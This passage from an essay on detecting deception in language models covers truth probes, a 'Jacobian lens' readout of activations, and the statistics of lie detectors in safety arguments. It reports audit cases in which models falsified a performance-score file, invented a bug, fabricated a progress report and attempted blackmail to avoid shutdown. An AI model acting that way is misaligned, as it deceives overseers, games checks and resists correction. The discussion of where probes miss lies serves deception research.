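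Berger first tested whether three small models could deceive without lying. For each of 97 questions, a model chose between an honest answer, a lie, and a misleading answer that was not false. When told to do this and shown two worked examples, Gemma picked the misleading answer 74 times and Llama 67 times. Mistral did no better than chance.

Berger then trained truth probes on about 6,200 other statements labeled true or false, and applied them to all three kinds of answer. He trained some probes on single statements and others on statements that followed a question in a short dialogue. The table gives the share of answers that each probe classified as false. He counts each such classification as detecting deception.

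| Model | Probe trained on | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Single statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma | Single statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral | Single statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral | Dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |

Berger concludes that ordinary truth probes tend to miss misleading answers, and that training probes on dialogues helps. Both conclusions are reasonable if the aim is to catch deception. But none of the misleading answers was false, so a probe that tracked truth should not have flagged any of them. By that standard, the probes trained on dialogues were worse, although they made fewer mistakes about honest answers. They may have flagged misleading answers because, in a dialogue, they respond to whether a statement correctly answers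 the question, and many of the misleading answers don't answer it at all. For example, one reply to a question about what hippos eat describes what African predators hunt.

The same result therefore counts as progress for someone who wants a useful alarm and as a warning for someone who wants to know what the model represents as false. (The Llama probes are the most informative here, because they classified about 90% of ordinary statements correctly. The Mistral probes managed only 61% to 66%.)

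Berger suggests that researchers look for second-order beliefs, meaning representations of what others believe. This fits the usual definition of deception better, because a deceiver tries to change what someone else believes. But researchers would also have to show that a state represents the listener as coming to believe something false, and not just that it correlates with awkward or evasive answers.

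### Reading internal states as words

A probe answers only the question that its makers trained it to answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a method that turns activations into a list of words without training on examples of lies. They call it the Jacobian lens. For an activation *h* in a middle layer, it computes

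lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*)).

Here *J* is the average effect of a small change to *h* on the model's final layer, at the same token and at later ones, over 1,000 varied prompts. *W* is the table the model uses to turn final activations into a score for every token, and "norm" and "softmax" rescale the numbers. A word ranks high if activations like *h* generally make the model more likely to output it, now or later.

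The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens prominently showed "Soccer". When they replaced the part of the activations that corresponded to "Soccer" with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model named rugby. In another test, the model copied an unrelated sentence while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

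The part of an activation that the lens can express is small but seems to matter a great deal for what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues split the activations for various concepts into this part and a remainder. The first part accounted for 6% to 7% of the variation. When they replaced it with the corresponding part for another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder.

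They also applied the lens to alignment audits, including the one Anthropic carried out before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that recorded it. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. In another case, the model failed to find a bug and decided to invent one, and the lens showed "fake" before the model's text had mentioned anything deceptive.

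These readouts give auditors good reasons to look more closely, but a single word doesn't express a whole proposition. "Fake" could be part of "this bug is fake", "this must not look fake" or "is this whole task fake?". Chalmers raised the same problem about *kill* and *humans*. We guess the rest of the thought from the transcript, and in these cases we are probably right, because the model did edit the file. Without such a record, the word would be much weaker evidence.

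An audit of Claude Opus 4.5 shows how the missing proposition can matter. The model searched for news about interpretability research, and the auditor returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported progress that it had made up. While the model read the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which supports the claim that it treated the results as fake. To conclude that the model lied, we would need evidence that it represented its own report as false, and those words aren't evidence of that.

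The lens avoids one source of the human simulator problem, since building it doesn't require anyone to label answers as true or false. But it shows only what the model is disposed to put into words, mostly as single tokens, and the model learned those words from people. A state whose content matches no human word would be hard to detect with the lens. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all strategic or misaligned thinking passes through the states the lens can read, and they think well-practised behaviour might not.

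The interventions are more informative about whether a state works as a belief. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early on. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. So the removed states affected both what the model wrote about its situation and what it did, as a representation of the scenario as artificial would.

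### Can a detector work without a theory of content?

The strongest practical reply to all these doubts builds on the "weak hope" from the opening section. People can use a lie detector without a theory of content, just as they use a smoke alarm without one, and they can measure how well it works in the cases where they use it. Cooney and colleagues add that the aim is to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. A model might even have a harmful goal without being aware of it, in which case an honest answer would not reveal the goal.

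This reply works when people use the detector to decide what to check next. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 10 are lies, and the detector catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. It will flag 8 lies and about 100 honest answers. Most of the flags are mistakes, but an auditor can read 108 answers far more easily than 10,000. If some of the mistakes are misleading answers like Bronston's, finding them is useful too. Auditors can often confirm their suspicions without knowing anything about belief, for example by looking up a citation or checking whether someone edited a file.

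It works less well when the only evidence of a lie is the model's supposed belief. The error rates in this example assume that somebody has already sorted the test answers into lies and honest mistakes. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by having the detector look for something they can observe, such as answers that contradict what the model says without pressure. A detector can be very good at finding those, but a positive result then means only that the model would answer differently without pressure, not that it has an internal state that represents the answer as false.

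The practical reply also gives little help with new kinds of cases. A high score on prompted lies did not carry over to trained ones, and EleutherAI's probes reversed without warning. To predict where a detector will fail, researchers need to know what it responds to. If a probe responds to instructions to deceive, for example, it shouldn't work on a model that lies without them. This is knowledge about causes and correlations, and researchers could have it while disagreeing about whether any of it counts as content. So a detector may not need a theory of content, but a good score alone is not enough to support it.

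The reply is weakest when people use a detector's silence to show that a model has nothing to hide. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a safety argument which claims, with at least 95% confidence, that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the model had such a belief and would deny it, and that the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest denials. With the Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy on prompted lies, 0.81, it would miss 37% of lies. If it stays silent, the chance of a hidden belief falls to

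(0.10 × 0.37) / (0.10 × 0.37 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 4.0%,

which is just good enough. With its balanced accuracy on trained lies, 0.65, it would miss 69%, and the chance would be 7.2%, which is not. The safety argument therefore depends on which set of lies better resembles those of a model that learned to lie by itself, and researchers don't have a collection of such models to test.

Cooney and colleagues still see a good reason to want evidence about a model's beliefs. A single dangerous action might be a mistake the model is unlikely to repeat, but evidence that it also had a harmful goal would suggest that it will try again. That prediction depends on the model's internal state having the same content and influence in untested situations, which a correlation with past lies does not establish.
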